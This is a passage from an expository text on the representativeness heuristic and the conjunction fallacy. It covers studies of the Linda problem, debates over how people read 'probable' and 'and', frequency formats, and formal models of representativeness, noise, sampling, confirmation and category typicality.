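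Tversky and Kahneman recognised that some apparent errors are only misunderstandings. In an early study, most people said that a person described to them was more likely to be a physical education teacher than a teacher. But people may use "teacher" to mean someone who teaches other subjects, much as they often use "animal" to exclude insects.

"Bank teller" could be ambiguous for a different reason. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, for example by saying what is relevant and giving enough information. Listeners use this expectation to infer things the speaker has not said, which are called conversational implicatures. If a café offers "coffee" and "coffee with milk", customers will assume that the first comes without milk. Similarly, someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active feminist" may take the first to mean a bank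 teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, it is reasonable to think the second more probable.

Several experiments tried to prevent this reading. The table gives results from four of them for the Linda problem, mostly taken from Hertwig and Gigerenzer's survey. The first row repeats Tversky and Kahneman's result and compares it with their other test on the same rating scale.

| Change to the problem | Errors before | Errors after |
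|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 82% | 57% |
| A similar phrase with "regardless of whether or not" | 77% | 56% |
| "Bank teller who is not a feminist" added to the list | 80% | 77% |
| "May or may not be active in the feminist movement", in a question about Linda ten years later | 75% | 21% |

Adding the third statement ought to work well, because a list would not normally give the same option twice in different words. The addition hardly changed the answers about Linda, but it reduced the errors about Bill from 77% to 49%. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson also included such a statement in *The conjunction fallacy* (2004). According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a 2020 review, they found fewer errors than in the original studies, but the error was still common.

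Dulany and Hilton instead asked people afterwards how they had understood "bank teller". Of 61 people, 32 had ranked the conjunction higher, and 16 of them said they had taken "bank teller" to include feminists. By this standard, only those 16, or 26% of the 61, had really broken the rule. This figure may be too low, since people who have just realised their mistake have a reason to choose an interpretation that excuses it.

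Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate from studies like these that 20% to 50% of people understand "bank teller" to exclude feminists. This reading is common enough to inflate the original error rates considerably, but it does not explain the results of the indirect tests. In those tests, the people who judged "bank teller" never saw the conjunction, so they could not infer from the contrast that Linda was not a feminist.

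### What people mean by "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the word "probable" was a larger source of misunderstanding. In ordinary language it can mean plausible, believable or supported by the evidence. The German word in their experiments, *wahrscheinlich*, derives from a Latin word that combines "true" and "similar".

Grice's theory explains why people might choose one of these other meanings. Participants don't need the description of Linda to work out that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If they assume that the experimenter included the description for a reason, they will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

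Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich to find out what people thought "probability" meant. Fifteen of them made the error. The students then explained the word as if to someone who did not know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency". The most common were "possibility" (nine) and "correspondence" (six).

This confirms that few people were thinking of a mathematical quantity, but it does not excuse all the answers. Someone ranking by plausibility or fit could reasonably put the conjunction higher, but 13 of the 39 paraphrases were "possibility" or "conceivability", which give no obvious reason to do so, at least if people meant them literally. If it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is possible that she is a bank teller, and the conjunction rule holds in the formal theory of possibility too.

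In a second experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students how good an example Linda was of each category before asking about probability. These students had already used the description, and would have no reason to read the probability question as the same question again. The share who made the error fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%.

The result fits both their theory and Kahneman's. A person who has just answered a question about resemblance may realise that the next one, about probability, is different and correct their first impression. The students' comments while thinking aloud do not show which theory is right. Of the 16 who gave both judgements and ranked the conjunction last, 5 mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Another 7 wrongly thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller, which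 also leads to the correct ranking.

A more direct way to avoid the ambiguity is to ask people to bet, since anyone who wants the money should choose the more probable outcome, whatever they think "probable" means. This reduced the errors about Linda to 56%. In a game of chance, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine or watch 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared on successive rolls:

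- Red, green, red, red, red.
- Green, red, green, red, red, red.
- Green, red, red, red, red, red.

The second sequence contains the whole of the first, so it can win only if the first does too. But it looks more like rolls of a mostly green die. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing.

Macdonald suggested that these students may have thought that only the numbers of reds and greens mattered, not their order. The second sequence would then be the best choice, because the probability of exactly two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for exactly one green in five. When another 88 students read an argument for each of the first two sequences, 76% accepted the correct argument, but this does not show how the earlier students had understood the bet.

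In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson used bets to discourage both ambiguity about the word "probable" and the reading of "A" as "A and not B". Each bet on a conjunction came with a reminder that both events had to happen for the person to win. Many people still valued the conjunction more highly than one of its parts. The word "probable" and the meaning of the single statement therefore don't explain all conjunction errors.

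Some research had suggested that people avoid certain biases when they read in a foreign language, perhaps because they react less emotionally or think more carefully. In 2018 Vives, Aparici and Costa tested this on representativeness problems and did not find that using a foreign language reduced errors.

### What people mean by "and"

The word "and" can join two groups rather than pick out the people who belong to both. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party does not mean only colleagues who are also friends. If people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, they should expect that group to be larger than the group of bank tellers.

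On this reading, however, there should also be at least as many "bank tellers and feminists" as feminists, yet people usually rank the conjunction well below "feminist". In an experiment by Macdonald and Gilhooly that Hertwig and Gigerenzer report, the average ranks were 2.0 for "feminist", 4.6 for the conjunction and 5.9 for "bank teller". Some people may have joined the two groups, but most cannot have understood the question that way.

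Tversky and Kahneman checked how people understood "and" with a problem about the tennis player Bjorn Borg, who had just won Wimbledon for the fifth time. They asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the next year's final, and 72% thought he was more likely to "lose the first set but win the match" than to "lose the first set". The researchers then showed 56 other people possible results of the match, set by set, and asked which results agreed with each statement. Nearly all of them counted "lose the first set but win the match" as true only when both things happened, and counted "lose the first set" as true when Borg lost that set, whether or not he went on to win the match.

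The Borg problem also rules out the explanation that people reverse the conditional. With Linda, they might be judging how likely a bank teller is to have her personality, but it makes no sense to ask how likely Borg is to reach the final given that he loses its first set.

Researchers argued about the meaning of "and" for decades. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss argued in 2008 that the supposed errors reflected reasonable interpretations of the word. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the same procedure to check how people interpreted it, and reported results that contradicted the 2008 paper's data and conclusions. Other researchers have asked people to mark their interpretation on a diagram of overlapping circles. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* concludes that misunderstandings had somewhat inflated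 the original error rates, but that a well-chosen, carefully worded problem can still produce errors in more than half of judgements.

### Two hundred women like Linda

People make far fewer conjunction errors when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman found this themselves with the heart attack problem. In one version, they asked for percentages of the men in the survey. In another, they asked for the number out of 100 men, and had some participants estimate how many were over 55 before estimating the conjunction.

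| Question | Errors |
|---|---|
| Percentage of men | 65% |
| Percentage of men, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Number out of 100 men | 25% |
| Number out of 100 men, after estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individual men reduced errors by helping people to picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer instead attributed the reduction to the wording of the question, because "how many" has a clearer meaning than "how probable". They told students that 200 women fit Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another.

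To compare the two explanations, they changed one feature at a time. When they described only Linda and asked about 200 women like her, 20% of students made the error. When they also left out the number 200, 16% did. But when they described 200 women, said that Linda was one of them picked at random, and asked for the probabilities of statements about her, such as that she was a bank teller, 67% of students made the error.

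The number 200 therefore does not cause the difference. Changing "how probable" to "how many" removes an ambiguous word, but it also makes the question about a group of women instead of one woman, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's explanation. The two accounts are hard to separate because any natural question about frequency makes both changes.

Part of the improvement in the frequency version comes from asking for a number instead of a ranking. Hertwig and Chase found that the error rate was about 30 percentage points lower when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. The usual problem asks people to rank probabilities and the frequency version asks for estimates, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of frequencies.

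### "And" compared with "and are"

All these frequency questions let people compare the conjunction with its parts. Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1996 that errors returned when one group estimated the number of "bank tellers" and another estimated the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig repeated this in Munich, with 1,000 women. The median estimate was 95 for bank tellers and 250 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 23 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About 30% of those who saw the wording with "and" asked the experimenter whether it meant women in both groups or in either.

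Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to test their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked how many of 100 people like Linda were "bank tellers", how many were "bank tellers and feminists", and how many were "bank tellers and are feminists". Each participant answered only one of these questions. The phrase "and are" is awkward but hard to read as joining two groups. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not.

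They also asked about James, the son of two artists, who dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. The question was how many of 100 people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The experiments differed in how many filler questions they included. The table gives the average estimates.

| | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
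| "And" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "And are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| "And" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| "And are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |

With one filler, both phrases produced the error for Linda but not for James. With no fillers, "and" produced the error for both people, but "and are" did not. With five fillers, both phrases produced it for both people. Neither researcher had predicted this pattern.

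Kahneman concluded that the ambiguity of "and" could not be the cause, because "and are" had the same effect when there were fillers. He suggested that fillers encourage people to compare categories by picturing a typical member of each, while a single question lets them notice exactly what "and are" means. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only part of the explanation, but argued that the fillers had created some of the errors. The average for bank tellers was 21.4 without fillers and 14.3 with five, while the average for "bank tellers and are feminists" barely changed. The experiments used students from different universities, so the fillers may not fully explain these differences.

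Hertwig also objected more generally to comparing separate groups. Nobody in these experiments gave two inconsistent answers, and people may judge the same scale differently depending on what comes to mind. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum demonstrated this in "How to show that 9 > 221". One group rated how large the number 9 is, and another rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9, presumably because the groups had different numbers in mind for comparison. Kahneman and Tversky replied to such criticism that using separate groups is closer to everyday life, where people seldom see a conjunction next to one of its parts.

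In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment without fillers. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,032 people online, about 250 for each question.

| Linda | Average estimate | James | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 9.9 | Republicans | 18.4 |
| "And" | 18.8 | "And" | 15.2 |
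| "And are" | 19.6 | "And are" | 15.6 |
| Feminists | 58.4 | Artists | 36.2 |

For Linda, the "and" and "and are" conjunctions both received about twice the average estimate for bank tellers. Hertwig's explanation, that some people read "and" as joining the two groups, could account for the "and" averages but does not predict the equally large error for "and are". The "and" averages would be much the same if about 18% of people had read it that way and given the average estimate for feminists, while everyone else had given the average for bank tellers. The "and are" result also fits poorly with Kahneman's suggestion that people reason more carefully about that wording when there are no fillers.

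People made no conjunction error about James with either phrase. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that his sketch was less effective than Linda's, since participants thought that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists, while 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. Participants also thought that Republicans were more common among people like James than bank tellers were among people like Linda. Earlier research had found that conjunction errors are most likely when one part seems very probable and the other very improbable. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. A direct test would vary how well the description fits "artist" and keep the rest of the problem the same.

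## Formal measures of representativeness

A researcher would need to measure how representative James's sketch is to find out whether it was too weak to cause an error. Kahneman and Tversky measured representativeness by asking people, and thought no other definition was necessary. Other researchers have proposed formulas that calculate it from the features of a case or from how common those features are. These formulas partly address Gigerenzer's complaint about vagueness, because their predictions can turn out to be wrong. They also make different predictions, so experiments can help researchers choose between them.

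### Similarity to a prototype

One kind of formula compares a case with the prototype of each category. Nilsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003), in *From Prototypes to Exemplars*, used cases with four features. A feature that matches the prototype counts as 1, and a feature that doesn't match counts as s, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the four numbers gives the similarity. The judged probability that the case belongs to category A rather than category B is:

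P(A) = similarity to prototype A / (similarity to prototype A + similarity to prototype B)

If s is 0.1 and a case differs from prototype A in one feature and from prototype B in the other three, its similarities to A and B are 0.1 and 0.1³ (0.001). The judged probability of A is then 0.1/0.101, or about 99%. The formula contains no base rate, so anyone who judged this way would neglect base rates completely.

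People might instead remember individual cases, which psychologists call exemplars. They would compare a new case with each remembered case and add up the similarities for each category. A common kind of case would then count many times, so its frequency would affect the answer.

To compare the two methods, Nilsson and colleagues invented an insect called the Deathbug, which is sometimes poisonous. Thirty students each saw 240 bugs. For each one, they judged whether it was dangerous, said how confident they were, and then learned the answer. One misleading kind of bug shared three of its four features with the typical dangerous bug, but five out of six bugs of this kind were harmless. Another kind looked harmless but was usually dangerous. If s is 0.1, the prototype formula gives the first kind a 99% chance of being dangerous, but comparing it with all the bugs in a set of 60 gives 34%.

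Over the first 60 bugs, the students' average judgements of the misleading kinds followed the prototypes, then moved towards the exemplars. The shift was slower in a version of the task where the bugs' colours and markings varied more, and most students in that version still seemed to be using prototypes at the end.

The results for all 12 kinds of bug were less clear. The exemplar formula fitted better at every stage except the first 60 bugs in the more varied version. The researchers concluded that some students were using prototypes and others exemplars, and that the proportions changed with practice. Most of the problems about engineers, taxis and bank tellers gave people no cases to learn from, which may have encouraged them to use prototypes. Nilsson, Juslin and Olsson later returned to the question of whether prototypes or exemplars underlie the representativeness heuristic in *Exemplars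 in the mist* (2008).

### Measures based on frequency

Imagine a harbour town and an inland town with the same number of workers, who travel to work as follows.

| Way of travelling | Harbour town | Inland town | Harbour ÷ inland | Harbour − inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 72% | 0.83 | −12 points |
| Bicycle | 35% | 27% | 1.30 | +8 points |
| Boat | 5% | 1% | 5.00 | +4 points |

Which way of travelling is most representative of the harbour town depends on the measure. Cars rank first by probability, given that someone works in the harbour town. Boats rank first by the ratio of this probability between the two towns, since they are rare in both but five times as common in the harbour town. Bicycles rank first by the difference in probability between the towns.

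### The probability of the evidence given the category

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed in 1995 that representativeness, if it has an exact meaning, is P(D | H), the probability of the data given the hypothesis. Statisticians call this the likelihood of the hypothesis. The proposal can explain some of the classic errors, since a person who answers with P(D | H) ignores the base rate, and Linda's description is probably more likely given that she is a feminist bank teller than given that she is a bank teller.

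Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) argue in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* that this measure cannot be right in general. Every exact sequence of five tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, but people find some sequences much more representative than others. The answers about Hollywood actresses are another counterexample, since people found the rarer trait more representative.

The measure also fails for samples. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed 138 students drawings of thirty factory "widgets" that differed only in size. The students rated from 1 to 10 how well each of three samples represented the factory's output. Each sample contained one widget of average size, one smaller and one larger. The smaller and larger widgets were 0.05 standard deviations from the average in the narrow sample, 1 in another and 2.85 in the remaining one.

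The narrow sample has the highest likelihood, because sizes close to the average are the most common. But its average rating was 5.2, compared with 7.1 for the intermediate sample and 6.9 for the broad one. Another 135 students rated samples of birds. A robin, an eagle and a seagull scored 6.3; a robin, an ostrich and a penguin scored 5.3; and three robins scored 5.1, although a separate group had rated the robin as the most representative of these birds individually. A sample can therefore be less representative than another even when its members are individually more representative.

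The most representative sequence of outcomes can also differ from the most probable one. In the 2025 study *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, participants had to choose the most probable of several compound events. The most probable was BBB, three occurrences of the more common outcome, but the most representative was BBY. If B happens two times out of three, for example, BBB has a probability of about 30%, and BBY, in that order, about 15%. People who reported higher emotional dominance, a feeling of being in control, were more likely to choose BBY over BBB. The study measured this feeling rather than inducing it, so the result doesn't show that feeling in control causes the mistake.

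### The likelihood ratio

Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed that data are representative of a hypothesis if they are good evidence for it compared with the alternatives:

R(d, h) = log [P(d | h) / P(d | not h)]

The ratio inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio from the odds form of Bayes' rule. If there are several alternatives, P(d | not h) is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by how probable each alternative is when h is false. The logarithm preserves the order of the results and makes R positive when the data support the hypothesis and negative when they count against it.

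Tenenbaum and Griffiths illustrate this with five tosses of a coin that may be fair, two-headed, or weighted to land heads 60% of the time. They assume the two unfair coins are equally probable.

| | Five heads | A given order of three heads and two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Two-headed coin | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted coin | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Average for the unfair coins | 0.539 | 0.017 |
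| R for the fair coin | −2.85 | 0.59 |

A fair coin is equally likely to produce HHHHH or HTHTH, but an unfair coin is much more likely to produce HHHHH. HTHTH is therefore more representative of a fair coin. This judgment depends on which alternatives people have in mind. If the only alternative were a coin that always alternated between heads and tails, HHHHH would be excellent evidence of a fair coin, and HTHTH would be poor evidence.

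The same approach works for samples of objects. For a sample of N widgets from a factory whose sizes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes:

R = N log S − [N(m − μ)² + S] / σ²

Here m is the average size in the sample and S is the sum of the squared deviations from m. The formula leaves out a term that is constant for samples of a given size. R is highest when the sample has the same mean and spread as the factory's output. With σ equal to 1, R is 0.1 for the intermediate sample of widgets, −7.9 for the broad one and −15.9 for the narrow one. The students' ratings followed the same order, but they rated the broad sample almost as highly as the intermediate one, a much smaller gap than the formula predicts.

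On this account, people's sense of representativeness is rational. They go wrong only when they use it to answer a question about probability, as in the study of engineers and lawyers.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths compared three measures of representativeness with the ratings of 278 students. The students saw four sequences of eight coin tosses, such as HHTHTTTH and HHHHHHHH. They rated how representative each was of a fair coin, a coin that always alternates between heads and tails, a coin that mostly lands heads and a coin that always lands heads. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the likelihood ratio, 0.92 with similarity and 0.87 with likelihood alone.

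These differences are small, given that the test used only 16 average ratings. The likelihood ratio is simpler than the similarity formula, which needed two extra numbers, chosen to fit the data, to weight the number of heads and the number of alternations. Likelihood alone has a more basic problem, because it must give all four sequences the same rating for a fair coin.

In a second comparison, Tenenbaum and Griffiths used older data on arguments such as "horses, cows and rhinos have this property, so all mammals have it". They took the judged strength of each argument as a sign of how well its three animals represented mammals. Across 45 arguments, judged strength had a correlation of 0.80 with the likelihood ratio and −0.31 with likelihood alone. The second correlation was negative because three similar animals close to the average mammal have a high likelihood but make a weak argument.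 A similarity formula that matched each mammal with the most similar of the three animals had a correlation of 0.88, which was not significantly different from 0.80. A formula that added up all the similarities had a correlation of −0.26.

"Similarity" can therefore mean a formula that works very well or one that fails, and the concept alone doesn't determine which to use. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggest that the two approaches may be compatible, with similarity describing how people make the judgement and the likelihood ratio explaining why they compare some features rather than others.

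### The ratio between groups and the stereotype model

Tenenbaum and Griffiths measured people's impressions of representativeness. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, used almost the same ratio to predict mistaken beliefs. They define the representativeness of a trait t for a group G, compared with another group −G, as:

R(t, G, −G) = P(t | G) / P(t | −G)

Tversky and Kahneman remarked in 1983 that an attribute is representative of a class if it is much more common in that class than in a "relevant reference class".

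Their main example is the belief that people in Florida are elderly. Florida's age distribution is much like that of the rest of the United States. Only about 17% of Floridians are 65 or over, and the largest group is aged 19 to 44. But the ratio of Florida's share to the rest of the country's is highest for people 65 or over, so that age group comes to mind. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, though only about 10% of them are.

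In the model, people have the true proportions in memory, but the most representative traits come to mind first and receive too much weight. One version of the formula is:

believed share of t = P(t | G) × R(t, G, −G)^θ / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all traits, so the believed shares add up to 100%. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion, and beliefs are accurate when θ is 0. In another version, people remember only the most representative traits. The table applies these versions to the harbour town.

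| Way of travelling | True share | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share if people recall only the two most representative ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Bicycle | 35% | 37.7% | 87.5% |
| Boat | 5% | 20.8% | 12.5% |

When θ is 1, people believe that boats are about four times as common as they really are, but still know that most workers don't use one. This is a milder error than answering with the stereotype alone.

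The model predicts that beliefs about a group will change with the comparison group. Suppose people compare the harbour town with an island town where 75% of workers drive, 15% cycle and 10% go by boat. The ratio becomes 0.5 for boats and 2.3 for bicycles, so the harbour town should seem like a town of cyclists. Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction with groups of everyday objects. They kept one group the same and changed the group shown next to it, so that some types became more representative. Participants' estimates for the unchanged group shifted towards those types.

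They also compared Americans' political views with what people believed those views to be. People exaggerated the average differences between Democrats and Republicans, especially on issues where the formula predicted a larger distortion. These surveys cannot rule out every other cause, such as news coverage of extreme politicians, but the experiment with objects shows that the comparison group can affect beliefs without such coverage.

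Stereotypes in this model exaggerate real differences, so they contain what psychologists call a kernel of truth. They are least accurate when groups are similar. If the traits have the same order of frequency in both groups, the groups share a most common trait, but that trait can be the most representative of only one of them. Cars, for example, are the most common choice in both towns but are representative only of the inland town. Stereotypes are more reliable when the most common traits differ, as with hair colour in Sweden and in Europe as a whole.

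Bordalo and colleagues deny that people who stereotype are simply reversing a conditional probability. For example, the stereotype of the Irish as red-haired leads people to overestimate the share of Irish people with red hair. Reversing the probability would lead them to underestimate it, because so few people are Irish that the probability of being Irish, given red hair, is very small.

A drawback of the ratio is that it can be very large for a trait that hardly anyone has. If one person in 1,000 in a town kept a pet monkey, compared with one in 100,000 elsewhere, the ratio would be 100. Bordalo and colleagues accept that people may also recall common traits more easily, and they offer a version of the model that allows for this. The researchers must also decide which traits and which comparison group people have in mind. A survey question often settles both, but in other cases they compare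 the group with the rest of the population. Gigerenzer's objection still partly applies in those cases, because a researcher who can choose the comparison after seeing the results can explain almost anything.

Kahana, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Associative learning and representativeness*, try to explain why an irrelevant comparison affects people's judgments. Someone who wants to know how many workers in the harbour town travel by boat has no reason to consider the inland town. But if memory works by association, "boat" will bring the harbour town to mind less strongly when that word is also associated with other places. Their model derives the main experimental findings from general principles of memory, without assuming representativeness.

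### Contingency

Psychologists who study learning usually measure an association by a difference instead of a ratio. The contingency of an outcome O on a cue C is:

ΔP = P(O | C) − P(O | not C)

ΔP is the share of a group that has a trait minus the share of the comparison group that has it. In the table of ways to travel, ΔP for the harbour town is 8 percentage points for bicycles and 4 for boats. A difference gives less weight than a ratio to traits that are rare in both groups.

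Van Rooij's *Generics and typicality* summarises the experiments on rats that made the measure important. Pavlov had thought that an animal associates a sound with food or a shock according to how often the two occur together. In 1968 Robert Rescorla found that occurring together was not enough. Rats learned to fear a tone if shocks were more frequent just after it than at other times, and the larger the difference, the more they feared it. They could learn this even if a shock followed only 12% of the tones, as long as shocks were rarer without a tone. If shocks are equally common with and without the tone, ΔP is zero, however often the two occur together.

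People learn associations in a similar way, and some psychologists think people use the strength of an association to judge probability. A football team might win half its games when a player called Johan plays, but very few when he does not. People tend to expect a win when Johan plays because his presence makes such a difference, even though the probability is only 50%. As van Rooij reports, David Lagnado and David Shanks showed in 2002 that this theory can account for the conjunction fallacy. It also predicts base-rate neglect.

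ΔP ranges from −1 to 1, so it is not itself a probability. The theory needs a further rule to turn it into one, usually a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without this rule, ΔP predicts which of two outcomes people will judge more probable, but not what probability they will give.

Van Rooij uses ΔP to explain the meaning of generic sentences such as "Lions have manes", and adds two refinements. One is to multiply ΔP by the emotional intensity of the feature, because animals learn faster from a stronger shock. The other, for features that are common almost everywhere, is the relative difference:

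relative difference = ΔP / [1 − P(O | not C)]

If 99% of one group and 90% of another have a feature, ΔP is only 0.09. But with the second group at 90%, ΔP could be at most 0.10, so the relative difference is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9.

### Random noise and mental sampling

Some of the errors that these measures explain could arise without representativeness. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people estimate probabilities in the correct way, by remembering cases and counting, but make random mistakes as they count. If d is the chance of miscounting any one case, the average estimate of P(A) will be:

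(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

With the noise level d at 10%, people will on average judge a probability of 2% to be 11.6% and one of 98% to be 88.4%. The noise produces a bias because an extreme probability leaves more room for error on one side than on the other. This explains the conservatism that Edwards observed with poker chips, which representativeness does not explain.

The noise model also explains some conjunction errors. If almost every bank teller who fits Linda's description is a feminist, "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" have nearly the same probability, and random mistakes will often put them in the wrong order. If both estimates are equally noisy, this should happen less than half the time. To explain higher error rates, Costello and Watts assume that estimates of conjunctions are noisier because they involve more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the true probabilities are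 2% for "bank teller" and 1.8% for "feminist bank teller". If d is 10% for the first and 15% for the second, the average estimates will be 11.6% and 16.3%.

Their best evidence comes from combining several judgements. Probability theory requires that:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If the noise is the same for all four estimates, it adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so people's combined answers should average zero even though each estimate is biased. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero, which representativeness gives no reason to expect.

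Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, attribute similar errors to the small number of cases that people consider. On this theory, the brain never calculates with probabilities. It recalls or imagines a few cases and bases an estimate on them. Since a few cases are weak evidence, it is sensible to pull the estimate away from the extremes:

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of cases, S is the number in which the event happens, and β sets the size of the adjustment. If β is 1 and someone imagines ten women like Linda, none of them a bank teller, the estimate is 1/12, or 8%, which is more reasonable than concluding that she cannot be one. If the person imagines only five women when considering "feminist bank teller", and finds none, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. Each adjustment is sensible, but the two estimates together break the conjunction rule.

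The two theories predict the same pattern of average estimates if d equals β/(N + 2β), so researchers cannot tell from averages of simple estimates whether people miscount cases or deliberately adjust for having so few of them.

Neither theory fully explains why errors depend so closely on what a problem is about. In the Tom W. study, the likelihood rankings followed similarity and were negatively correlated with the base rates. Random errors would weaken a positive correlation with the base rates but would not make it negative. A sampling theory could explain the result if people imagined mostly students who matched Tom's stereotype, but it would then need something like representativeness to explain why those students come to mind.

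Another suggestion is that people combine information by adding or averaging, which is easier than multiplying. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) argue that people do this because they consider pieces of information one at a time and can hold only a little in mind. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist and a 4% chance that she is a bank teller, averaging gives a 42% chance that she is both, well above the 4% for "bank teller" alone. However, averaging cannot explain some conjunction errors, such as those in the problem about the runner.

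### Evidential support

Philosophers distinguish how probable a hypothesis is from how much the evidence supports it. One measure of support, or confirmation, is the increase in probability that the evidence produces:

support = P(h | e) − P(h)

Suppose that 3% of all women are bank tellers and 0.5% are feminist bank tellers. Among women who fit Linda's description, the figures are 2% and 1.8%. "Bank teller" is still more probable, as it must be, but the description lowers its probability by 1 percentage point and raises that of "feminist bank teller" by 1.3 percentage points. *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2007) suggests that people correctly judge how much the description supports each option, and then let that judgment guide their answers about probability.

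This theory is close to the formal versions of representativeness. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths use, is also a well-known measure of support. But support does not require resemblance, so it applies more naturally to the problem about Mr. F., because a heart attack is evidence that a man is over 55. However, judging by resemblance predicts the usual answer to the hospital problem, which a theory about what supports an added detail doesn't explain.

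In *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013), Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested whether errors depend on how probable the added detail is or on how much the evidence supports it. If people average, or make random mistakes, they should make more errors when the added detail is more probable. If they respond to support, they should make errors only when they think the evidence supports the added detail. Probable details are usually supported by the evidence too, but Linda, for example, very probably owns a coat, and her description makes this no more likely than it is for anyone else. In four experiments that varied probability and support separately, errors depended on support. This is a problem for the noise model, at least as an explanation of most conjunction errors.

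The question remains open. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) had already tested the theory of Crupi and colleagues in three experiments. It found cases that met all the theory's conditions but in which people did not tend to make the error, and support had at best a weak effect. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues replied to the 2013 paper by defending quantum probability theory. In this theory, the order in which a person considers two questions can change the answers, so thinking about feminism first can make "bank teller" seem more probable.

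Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?*, identify a problem with the 2013 experiments. Only the details that the evidence supported were relevant to the conversation. A description of Linda's politics raises the question of whether she is a feminist, but not whether she owns a coat. People may therefore have preferred the supported details because they were worth mentioning, as Grice's theory of conversation would suggest. To tell whether support or relevance explains the preference, an experiment has to include details that are relevant but unsupported.

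## Typicality in judgements about categories

In the Linda problem, people judge the probability of statements about one woman. They make similar errors about whole categories, such as furniture or lawyers, even when nobody describes an individual or mentions probability. These errors help show whether representativeness is a special way of judging probability or part of how people think about categories in general.

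### Members and ideas

A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, although both are birds. Typicality is how good an example of a category something is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people rate the members of everyday categories as more or less typical. Smith, Osherson and colleagues write in *Combining prototypes* (1988) that these ratings predict how quickly and accurately people categorise something and how easily they recall it.

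Typicality also affects whether people count something as a member at all. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to make the same 540 decisions about membership in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate cases such as bookends, and often changed their minds between sessions.

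A category has an extension and an intension. The extension of "furniture" is all the pieces of furniture in the world. The intension is the idea of furniture, which includes the features people associate with it. When James Hampton asked people to describe furniture, they said it is found in buildings, is made of wood and is for sitting on, among other things. A park bench and a glass table each lack some of these features but still belong to the extension.

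Resemblance depends on the idea of a category (its intension), so someone who judges probability by resemblance can break rules that apply to the category's members (its extension), such as the conjunction rule.

### Car headlights and furniture

If every lamp is furniture, and a car headlight is a lamp, then a car headlight is furniture. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) tested whether people reason this way. Twenty students judged whether 80 objects were beds, chairs, lamps, shelves or cases, and whether the objects were furniture. They also judged whether each of those five categories was a kind of furniture.

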